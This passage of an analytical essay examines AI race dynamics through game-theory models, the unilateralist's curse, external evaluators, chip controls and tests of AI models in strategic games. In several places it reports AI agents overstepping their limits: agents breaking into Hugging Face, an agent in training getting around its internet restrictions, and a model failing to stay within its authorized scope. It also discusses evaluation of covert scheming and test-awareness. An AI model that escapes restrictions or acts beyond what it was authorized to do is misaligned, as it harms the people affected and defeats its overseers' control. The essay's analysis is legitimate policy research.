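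In a less decisive race, public information still reassures states that are far apart in capability, and it does less harm to those that are close. With private information, a weak state cannot tell whether its rival is close, so it keeps taking risks, and in such a race it may win by luck with carelessly built technology. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private information is more dangerous when *m* is below about 6, and public information above that. Openness about capabilities can therefore make everyone safer early on, when nobody knows which methods will work, but become harmful as the technology nears completion.

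Their historical cases show both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented the rush. In contrast, Americans learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that the Soviet satellite program was further along than they had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to their own delayed program.

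These cases are better evidence that information affects how fast states race than that it affects safety, because Emery-Xu and colleagues do not measure the precautions either side gave up. The missile case also shows why a rival's own account is not enough. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and later admitted he was bluffing.

### When the loser can also cause the disaster

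A leader that knows it is far ahead can relax only if its rival's work is harmless until the race is over, but a laggard's experiments may be dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety depend on both sides' precautions, giving the winner's a weight of γ, between one-half and 1, and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ.

When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, counting the loser's precautions as well as the winner's multiplies the safety each chooses by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*), where γ is the weight on the winner's precautions and *e* is enmity. This holds as long as neither state would choose complete safety if only the winner's precautions counted. Suppose each would choose 0.8 in that case. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.55, so each chooses 0.44 and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent.

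Economists call this kind of problem *moral hazard*. Some of the benefit of a state's precautions now goes to its rival when the rival wins, and a hostile state puts little value on that. Each state also has less reason to be careful because its own conduct has less effect on the total risk. In addition, with public or private information, the loser is usually the weaker state, and weaker states tend to take more risks. Knowing a rival's capability is therefore not enough to judge the danger, because a rival that is far behind may be working carelessly.

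### Racing in secret

Restraint between Ash and Birch failed if cheating could go unnoticed for too long. AI companies can hide cheating by using a new model internally before they release it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In their setup, rivals see only deployed models, and only those models earn money or create danger.

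Suppose two firms have agreed to keep to the safety threshold, which rises at speed *g*. A firm that secretly goes at full speed, 1, gains 1 − *g* on its rival every period. If the rival can respond only after *L* periods, the cheater has by then built a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). Both firms race from then on, but the cheater keeps its lead.

With the same numbers as before and a hazard of 3 percent, pacing is worth 33.3 times a firm's initial profit. Cheating is worth 25 times that profit if the rival notices at once, 28.7 times if it notices after 5 periods, and 33.5 times if it notices after 12. Firms therefore keep pacing only if a rival would notice cheating within about 11.8 periods. If the hazard is 2.5 percent, the limit falls to 5.6 periods, because the race that follows cheating is less dangerous.

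The lag matters only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs, 2 and 5 percent. Pacing fails below 2 percent and can last above 5 percent, whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal research could shorten or eliminate the lag.

Their assumption that internal models are harmless is doubtful, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation. If secret work is dangerous in itself, a firm has another reason not to cheat, but an honest rival is exposed to that danger without knowing it.

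### Capability, compliance and danger

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness can make a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes restraint easier to sustain. The models' results seem to conflict, but a developer can learn three different things about a race, and each affects the developer's choices differently.

News of a rival's *capability* shows how close the race is. The models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues include no agreement between rivals, so this news can only change how hard each side competes.

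News of a rival's *compliance* shows whether it is keeping to a limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know they start level, and each needs to find out whether the other has sped up. If Ash will hold back only when it is at least two-thirds sure that Birch will too, as in Table 2, a reliable inspection can provide that confidence. The inspector may not have to reveal Birch's capability. If the limit is on the size of a training run, the inspector need only report that Birch has stayed below it. Keeping Birch's capability private is harder if the limit is on capability itself.

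Evidence about the *danger* can change the game for both sides. Ash and Birch both raced when Ash put the chance of disaster at 15 percent and Birch at 5 percent. Mutual restraint would become stable if tests persuaded Birch that the chance was 15 percent, but racing would be dominant for both if tests persuaded Ash that it was 5 percent. Birch has good reason to doubt evidence from Ash, which would gain if Birch slowed down, so an independent source is useful here too.

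### What outsiders could check in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while a company uses the model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo stood to benefit from this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument.

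According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began receiving employee-like access in October and will publish its risk assessments. METR had already used some of the company's confidential evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, including five passages left out of the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Such reviews mainly provide information about the danger. They may also reveal something about Anthropic's capability, since a judgment about whether AI can automate research depends on how good the AI is.

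OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four evaluators whose work also concerns the danger of AI: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

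The fourth evaluator, Transluce, has published its terms in detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access and may request redactions, though Transluce will report which of its own requests OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they could help OpenAI correct a mistake. But a rival would learn little about the hidden capabilities that matter in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

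Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's promise. Mother Jones makes a similar criticism in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

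Evaluators also depend on the companies for permission and sometimes for money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources saying that in early October OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information.

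Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for anyone to compare two rivals.

None of these arrangements yet checks whether companies keep to a common speed limit, because the White House Accord doesn't set one. If companies agreed on a limit, embedded evaluators could check compliance, but they would have to report breaches quickly, because even a careful report could leave a cheater with a year's lead if it appeared a year later.

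Rival governments would also have to trust evaluators whom the other side had let in. MIRI suggests monitoring data centers and chip production from outside. This could help verify a limit on computing power and give a rough idea of a rival's capability, but it could miss a better algorithm and would provide almost no evidence about whether the rival's AI was safe.

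## Can restraint hold when many actors have the technology?

Evaluators can work inside two companies. Watching fifty would be much harder, and a single company that escaped notice might cause the disaster.

Agreement is also harder to reach with more actors. In Table 2, Ash should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that Birch will. Suppose Ash instead faces several rivals who decide independently, and must be at least two-thirds sure that all of them will hold back. Each rival must then be about 96 percent likely to hold back if there are nine of them, and more than 99 percent likely if there are 49.

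Punishment works less well too. If Ash responds to one cheater by racing, it also endangers the developers that kept their word, and they may start racing as a result. False alarms become more common. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse each honest developer in 1 percent of years. With two developers, there is at least one false alarm in about 2 percent of years, and with fifty, in about 39 percent.

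### The most optimistic actor decides

Restraint can fail even if nobody wants to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles, which affects all twenty countries.

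Each country in the example wants what is best for the world. But when any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

Suppose a project is harmful, and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If *N* actors judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

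**Table 14. Chance that at least one actor goes ahead with a harmful project**

| Actors | Total chance if each has a 5% chance of acting | Chance each can have if the total is to stay at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.1% |

The value of *p* depends on how harmful the project is compared with the errors actors make in judging it. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), *p* is 16 percent, and four actors are enough for an even chance that at least one goes ahead.

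The formula assumes that the actors' mistakes are unrelated. If all fifty relied on the same study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 5 percent. Real experts read much of the same research but interpret it differently, so the true figure probably lies between these extremes.

Some historical cases fit the pattern. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia before Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859, partly for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, The Progressive, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than disclosure. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publishing it was a mistake.

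The curse also applies in reverse when any one actor can block a project. Suppose a useful treaty takes effect only if fifty countries ratify it, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The treaty fails 92 percent of the time. Having many actors can therefore make a disaster more likely and an agreement to prevent it harder to reach. A treaty that takes effect without unanimous support avoids the second problem, but leaves the countries that refused free to go ahead with the technology.

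### What well-meaning actors can do

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their evidence, discount their own judgment or defer to the group.

Sharing evidence may resolve a disagreement, but the actors may not know who the others are, and the evidence itself may be dangerous to spread. People can also disagree after seeing the same facts.

The idea of discounting one's judgment comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. A sensible bidder therefore bids less than its own estimate. Similarly, an actor should ask what a project is probably worth if everyone else has rejected it. In one example, good and bad projects are equally common, and the estimates are off by about as much as the projects' values vary. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two actors and to 1 for each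 of four.

The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people misunderstand the unilateralist's curse when they treat it as a flaw of collective action that affects all actors. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideal reasoners could manage the curse, but doubt that real people can do the calculation this requires.

Deferring to the group depends less on each actor's judgment. Suppose five actors consider a project whose net harm is as large as the typical error in their estimates of its value. If each can act alone, the project has a 58 percent chance of going ahead. The chance falls to 16 percent if one of them decides for all, and to 3 percent if a majority must agree, because three of them would have to make the same mistake.

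American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines. This shows that a large group of researchers can hold back together, though they had to do so for less than a year.

All these remedies depend on actors wanting to serve the common good. Bostrom and colleagues themselves describe a nation that takes part in a vote on cooling the planet but intends to go ahead whatever the result. A company racing for profit may not care about such a vote.

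Another objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favor conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues respond that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have partly corrected that bias.

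History is also a poor guide to catastrophes, because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived. Bold action could do good ninety-nine times and still be a bad habit if the hundredth time were fatal.

Society does not always need individuals to judge well. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong, who also helped write the model of racing teams, thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing. He lists rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI belongs to all three.

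### Why the most reckless player sets the level

When the actors are also rivals, the one that most wants to win can have the same effect as the most optimistic one. In Polborn's model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and all players suffer a catastrophe if any of them passes an unknown threshold. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger in the contest but bring it closer to the threshold.

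Polborn's main example is physicists' fear in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Whether a bomb of a given size could do this did not depend on which country tested it. So if one country was going to test a large bomb, a second country's test of an equally large one would have added no danger.

All the players in Polborn's model end up with the same restrictions on their technology, because the danger depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone has chosen. A player with tighter restrictions can loosen them to that level, which makes its technology stronger without adding danger. Even a player that greatly fears a catastrophe does better by matching the loosest restrictions.

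The player that values winning most determines how loose these common restrictions are. It has the strongest reason to exceed any shared limit, so a limit can last only if this player accepts it. If the others tried to settle on a safer limit, this player would exceed it and they would follow.

Table 15 applies Polborn's equilibrium condition to an example. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each player and losing safely is worth 0. A player that values victory at 0.1 would accept up to a 9 percent chance of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory, and one that values it at 0.5 would accept up to 33 percent. With two players, the one whose technology is 10 percent stronger wins 95 percent of the time.

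**Table 15. Chance of catastrophe in the least dangerous equilibrium**

| Players | All value victory at 0.1 | One values it at 0.5, the rest at 0.1 | Each has a 5% chance of valuing it at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 75% | 45% |
| 10 | 34% | 68% | 48% |
| 50 | 27% | 60% | 57% |

With ten players, one of whom is eager to win, the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent, and it would stay the same if the other nine cared even less about winning.

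In the first two columns of figures, the risk falls as the number of players grows. With more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to win the contest, but a catastrophe is still about as bad for the player that causes it. Polborn's simplified formula gives a steeper fall, to a risk of only 21 percent for ten similar players, because it covers only small changes in restrictions. At that level, one player could make its technology 10 percent stronger and raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent, which would be worth the added danger.

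In the last column, the players' values are random, and everyone learns them before choosing. The risk now rises with the number of players, because a larger group is more likely to include an eager player. Whether adding players improves safety therefore depends on how much they differ, and also on where the danger comes from. If each project could cause its own accident, as in Gan's model, every additional project would add to the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous.

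In Polborn's model, every player can match the strongest technology if they choose to. A real developer that is careless about safety might be careless about everything else too, and fall behind. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superintelligence, replies that companies often cut corners and stay competitive. It cites reports from July 2025 that xAI had won a contract from the US Department of Defense while a version of its chatbot was still calling itself Adolf Hitler. One contract is weak evidence, but it shows that an embarrassing failure doesn't always put a company out of the race.

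### How many can build it

Only the 40 or so countries that could build a nuclear bomb have to hold back from doing so. Building one takes enriched uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge, and making either material requires large facilities that inspectors can watch.

Making an engineered pathogen requires a laboratory rather than an industry. The number of laboratories that could do it is hard to estimate because ordinary medical research uses the same equipment. Armstrong discusses gain-of-function experiments on flu viruses, in which researchers give the virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. He notes that viruses have escaped even from high-security laboratories, and that attackers could use the published methods. The researchers defended their work by citing the usual scientific reviews, which were not designed for rare but enormous disasters.

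Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in that only a few companies can train the most capable models. But a trained model can spread like published research, because some companies publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough computing power can then run these *open-weight* models. The developer cannot withdraw them, and users can remove their safeguards. Publishing weights is therefore subject to the unilateralist's curse. If ten companies have models with a dangerous ability and nine keep their weights private, the tenth can still make that ability widely available by publishing its own.

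Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about three to seven months. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization, put the average gap since January at four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a figure near the top of that range for a newer open model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general ability on December 3 and found that the best open model, from China, was 93 days behind and the best American open model 177.

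The real gap may be larger. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

A short gap limits what the leaders can achieve by pausing alone. If they stop for a year while open-weight developers four months behind continue at their usual speed, the followers will catch up after four months and be eight months ahead when the pause ends. In practice, the followers would probably slow down, since they learn partly from the leaders. But these estimates suggest that American companies' lead is too short for their government to impose Gan's one-year delay alone.

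Even with a capable model, an actor may still be unable to cause a catastrophe. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports the argument that the practical barriers to nuclear and biological weapons are much higher than those to attacks on software. The barriers to software attacks are already low. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an open model used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to create working attacks for about $1,000 each.

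Open models also help defenders. @IT reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* considers the defensive benefit overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

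### Advanced chips as a chokepoint

If only a few companies can get the chips needed to train the best models, restraint at the frontier may require agreement among only those few. Recent events offer some support for this. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the United States tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies through data centers elsewhere in Asia, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu postponed its releases as a result. American companies have also made it harder to train new models on the output of their models, a method called *distillation*. Tom's Hardware estimates that the two measures could widen the gap between American and Chinese models to nine months.

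Chinese companies are looking for ways around the chip controls. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips. But according to figures in Tom's Hardware, when running a model, Nvidia's newest chip can do about 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's next one.

Chip controls restrict access to the frontier much more than they restrict access to any fixed level of ability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that continues, a dangerous ability that only three companies have today could be within reach of thousands of people next year, even if those companies are still the only ones at the frontier. Chip controls can therefore give governments and defenders time to prepare, but they cannot keep an ability scarce for long once someone has published the weights of a model that has it.

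Keeping the number of players small has its own dangers. In Armstrong's view, a company as large as Google or Microsoft can bring a harmful but popular product to so many people at once that governments are unlikely to regulate it away. A smaller company's mistake is easier to correct. Concentration also leaves the decision to very few people. Bostrom and colleagues consider three actors who can launch a project that will affect millions of others. Two of the three favor it, so a vote among them would approve it even though almost everyone else is against it.

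Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. But a small group is safer than a large one only if its members are not much more likely to do something disastrous than the large group's members. By the formula behind Table 14, two actors who each had a 23 percent chance of going ahead with a harmful project would be as dangerous as ten who each had a 5 percent chance.

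## Do real decision-makers behave as the models assume?

Nobody has measured how likely a real company or government is to go ahead with something disastrous. Modelers usually assume that each player acts as a single decision-maker, chooses whether to race based on its payoffs, and responds sensibly to its rivals. The Cold War, role-playing games, tests of AI models and the conduct of AI companies in 2026 all offer evidence about these assumptions, but each source has serious weaknesses.

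### Nuclear alarms

On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots to their planes. Thinking that war had begun, they were preparing to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

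In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tests two theories of accidents against the history of American nuclear weapons. The first is that an organization can run a dangerous technology safely if its leaders put safety first, train people well, install backups and learn from mistakes. The second comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex systems with little slack, small failures combine in ways nobody foresees, and that backups can make this worse. Nuclear weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military took their safety very seriously and no accidental war had occurred. Sagan still found that it fit the history better.

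One of his cases shows how a backup can add to the danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could say whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968, a B-52 on this mission crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, the accident would have looked like an attack on the radar.

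Such cases are evidence against treating a state as a single mind, but weaker evidence against the theory of deterrence. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, partly because he didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with only five, so he was in effect assuming that the enemy was rational. Defenders of deterrence can add that no alarm ever led to a launch, as one would expect when both sides have a secure second strike and so can wait.

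Seventy-five years without a nuclear war between the great powers is only weak evidence that deterrence is safe. If the risk had been 1 percent a year throughout, the chance of getting through those years without such a war would still have been 47 percent. At the 2 percent a year that David Gross suggests, it would have been 22 percent, and at 0.1 percent, 93 percent. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 and 1 percent equally likely should now favor the lower figure by only about two to one. The record makes risks well above 4 percent a year hard to believe, but we cannot tell from it whether nuclear deterrence is safe or likely to fail within a lifetime.

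Near misses do not settle the question either. Suppose there were twenty alarms serious enough to start a war. If each had a 1 percent chance of starting one, all twenty would pass harmlessly 82 percent of the time. If each had a 10 percent chance, all twenty would still pass harmlessly 12 percent of the time. Optimists and pessimists can therefore both cite the same record.

### People playing at a race

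Researchers can study how people behave in a race by having them play out an imaginary one many times. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The players, usually 8 to 12, form four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its AI research effort, without knowing what the others are choosing. It can keep its decisions secret. Each team has its own conditions for victory, but the game can also end in a catastrophe in which everybody loses.

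The companies generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments, but often gave it low priority in their own work. Teams usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalizing a company, and even then they often deceived each other. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. This fits the view that competition drives rivals to take too much risk.

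Other patterns fit the simplest models less well. Most of those models have one winner, but the teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Companies tended to side with their home governments, which turned four players into two blocs. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, an option the loser in Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't have. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to intervene like this, but they hope the threat alone will be enough. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

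It is doubtful that these games reveal much about real leaders. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions, and then wrote the paper. They compiled its lists of recurring patterns largely from memory, helped by written reports on 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, and one purpose of the game is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The players were also unusual, since in at least 25 games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their racing is more striking because one might expect such people to be more careful than most, but they may have been acting out the ruthless executives they imagined, and nobody's life or savings depended on the result.

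Laboratory experiments are less realistic, but they can put the players' own money at stake. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students in groups of six €40 each and ten rounds to contribute to a common fund. If a group failed to collect €120, its members risked losing everything they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when that risk was 90 percent, one group did when it was 50 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

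The students responded to the danger roughly as theory suggests. A student who contributed a fair share of €20 was certain to keep the other €20 if the group met its target. At a 10 percent risk, a student in a group where nobody contributed could expect to keep €36, so failure paid better than success. At a 90 percent risk, that fell to €4. Everyone then preferred success, but no student could achieve it alone, as in a Stag Hunt, and half the groups still failed. Even a large and well-understood danger therefore does not guarantee that people will coordinate. The experiment differs from a race, however, because nobody won a prize for being first and the students could see what others had contributed.

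### AI models as players

Researchers have also used AI models as the players. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dangerous situations, each built around one of six simple games. In one situation, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to build them.

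Each model played both sides. Table 16 shows how often some of them achieved the best combined result for the two sides.

**Table 16. How often AI models reached the best joint outcome**

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
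| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Across all six games, the AI models reached the best joint outcome 61 percent of the time, but individual models behaved very differently. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus almost always cooperated and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did, although both read the same stories. The payoffs in a game are therefore a poor guide to what a particular AI model will do.

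When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemmas and gave the models only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 percent of the time. Adding the numbers to the story also made most of them more selfish, and it lowered the rate of good joint outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by an average of 10.6 percentage points. This may be because the models give weight to harms that the story describes but the numbers leave out, in which case they may be choosing rationally in a different game. Or they may recognize a textbook exercise and give the textbook answer.

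The models also behaved somewhat as theory predicts when they learned about each other's intentions. When Cobben and colleagues let the players exchange messages in Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6 to 26 percent, and binding contracts raised them to 38 percent. Crashes increased because models that were told the other side would swerve often did not swerve themselves. A trusted mediator who privately advised both players worked much better, raising the rate of good joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games.

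These results come from single decisions with no real consequences, and newer models have replaced those in the table. GPT-5.1 both wrote and screened the scenarios, though two people who sorted a sample of 30 by game agreed on 26. Models might also behave well because they suspect they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of this suspicion in the models' written reasoning and found them in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

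None of this measures how a government would behave. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared people and AI models more directly. More than a hundred national security experts played through an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and AI models simulated the same players. The people and models broadly agreed but also differed significantly. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024) let AI models run imaginary nations and found that all five models tested sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict.

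Such tests matter most where officials take advice from AI. Judging by the results of GT-HarmBench, an official who describes a dispute to an AI adviser as a table of payoffs may get more aggressive advice than one who describes it in words.

### What the companies did in 2026

The strongest evidence should come from the companies themselves, and some of them did slow down in 2026. On August 18, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not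 reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

Anthropic showed a different kind of restraint. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev newsletter article critical of the company, Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on November 30. In it, he said that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights from theft. He said the company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. In October, Amodei had said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

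If restraint spread from one company to the next, the others should have slowed down too, but their releases show little sign of it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call for slower development in September. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that by November 19, Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had new versions of GPT-6, and Google had two new models. However, releases are weak evidence about the pace of research because a company may have trained a model months before releasing it. Training start dates would be more useful, but companies seldom publish them.

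The timing of OpenAI's pauses suggests that it was responding to its own accidents and not to a rival's restraint. This fits the idea that accidents teach developers how poorly they control their systems. The pauses are also some evidence against Tan's prediction that a warning would slow developers only if it led to new rules, because no government had imposed a slowdown. But fear of lawsuits, investigations or lost customers could have produced the same pauses. OpenAI's statement that it would resume once it was confident in its safeguards fits any of these explanations.

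Anthropic's reasons for delaying its training are harder to establish, and even the delay itself is hard to confirm. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The article does give one reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. But protecting a model from theft also protects the company's lead, so even a real delay does not show that Anthropic put safety ahead of winning. The company's existing products continued to appear on schedule.

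Anthropic's requests to lawmakers are more revealing. It will wait 14 days on its own, but Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. This fits the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a company accepts more delay when its rivals must accept it too. A cynic could reply that a company risks little by asking for a rule that may never pass. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #191* that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was weaker than another bill, the FRONTIER Act. This is a reason to doubt that the company's requests fully reflect the rules it would accept.

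Amodei argues that good practices can spread without a law, in what he calls a "race to the top". In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Practices that help a company attract staff could plausibly spread this way. A slower pace is less likely to, because a company that slows down loses part of its lead. Mowshowitz adds that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

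Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* notes that the United States and China, home to the leading developers, have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The White House Accord is voluntary. The article introduces an interview about an October proposal by more than two dozen researchers that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. This would hold back new training for perhaps ten years. The proposal would depend less on how companies behave because they would not have to keep choosing restraint, but governments would still have to make one decision to adopt it.

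### Whether to stop first

In late 2026, people who worry about AI argued over whether a careful company should stop before its rivals do. The writer Scott Alexander attacked one version of the idea, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), in *Against SURA*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, under which companies, employees and countries must stop whatever others do, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

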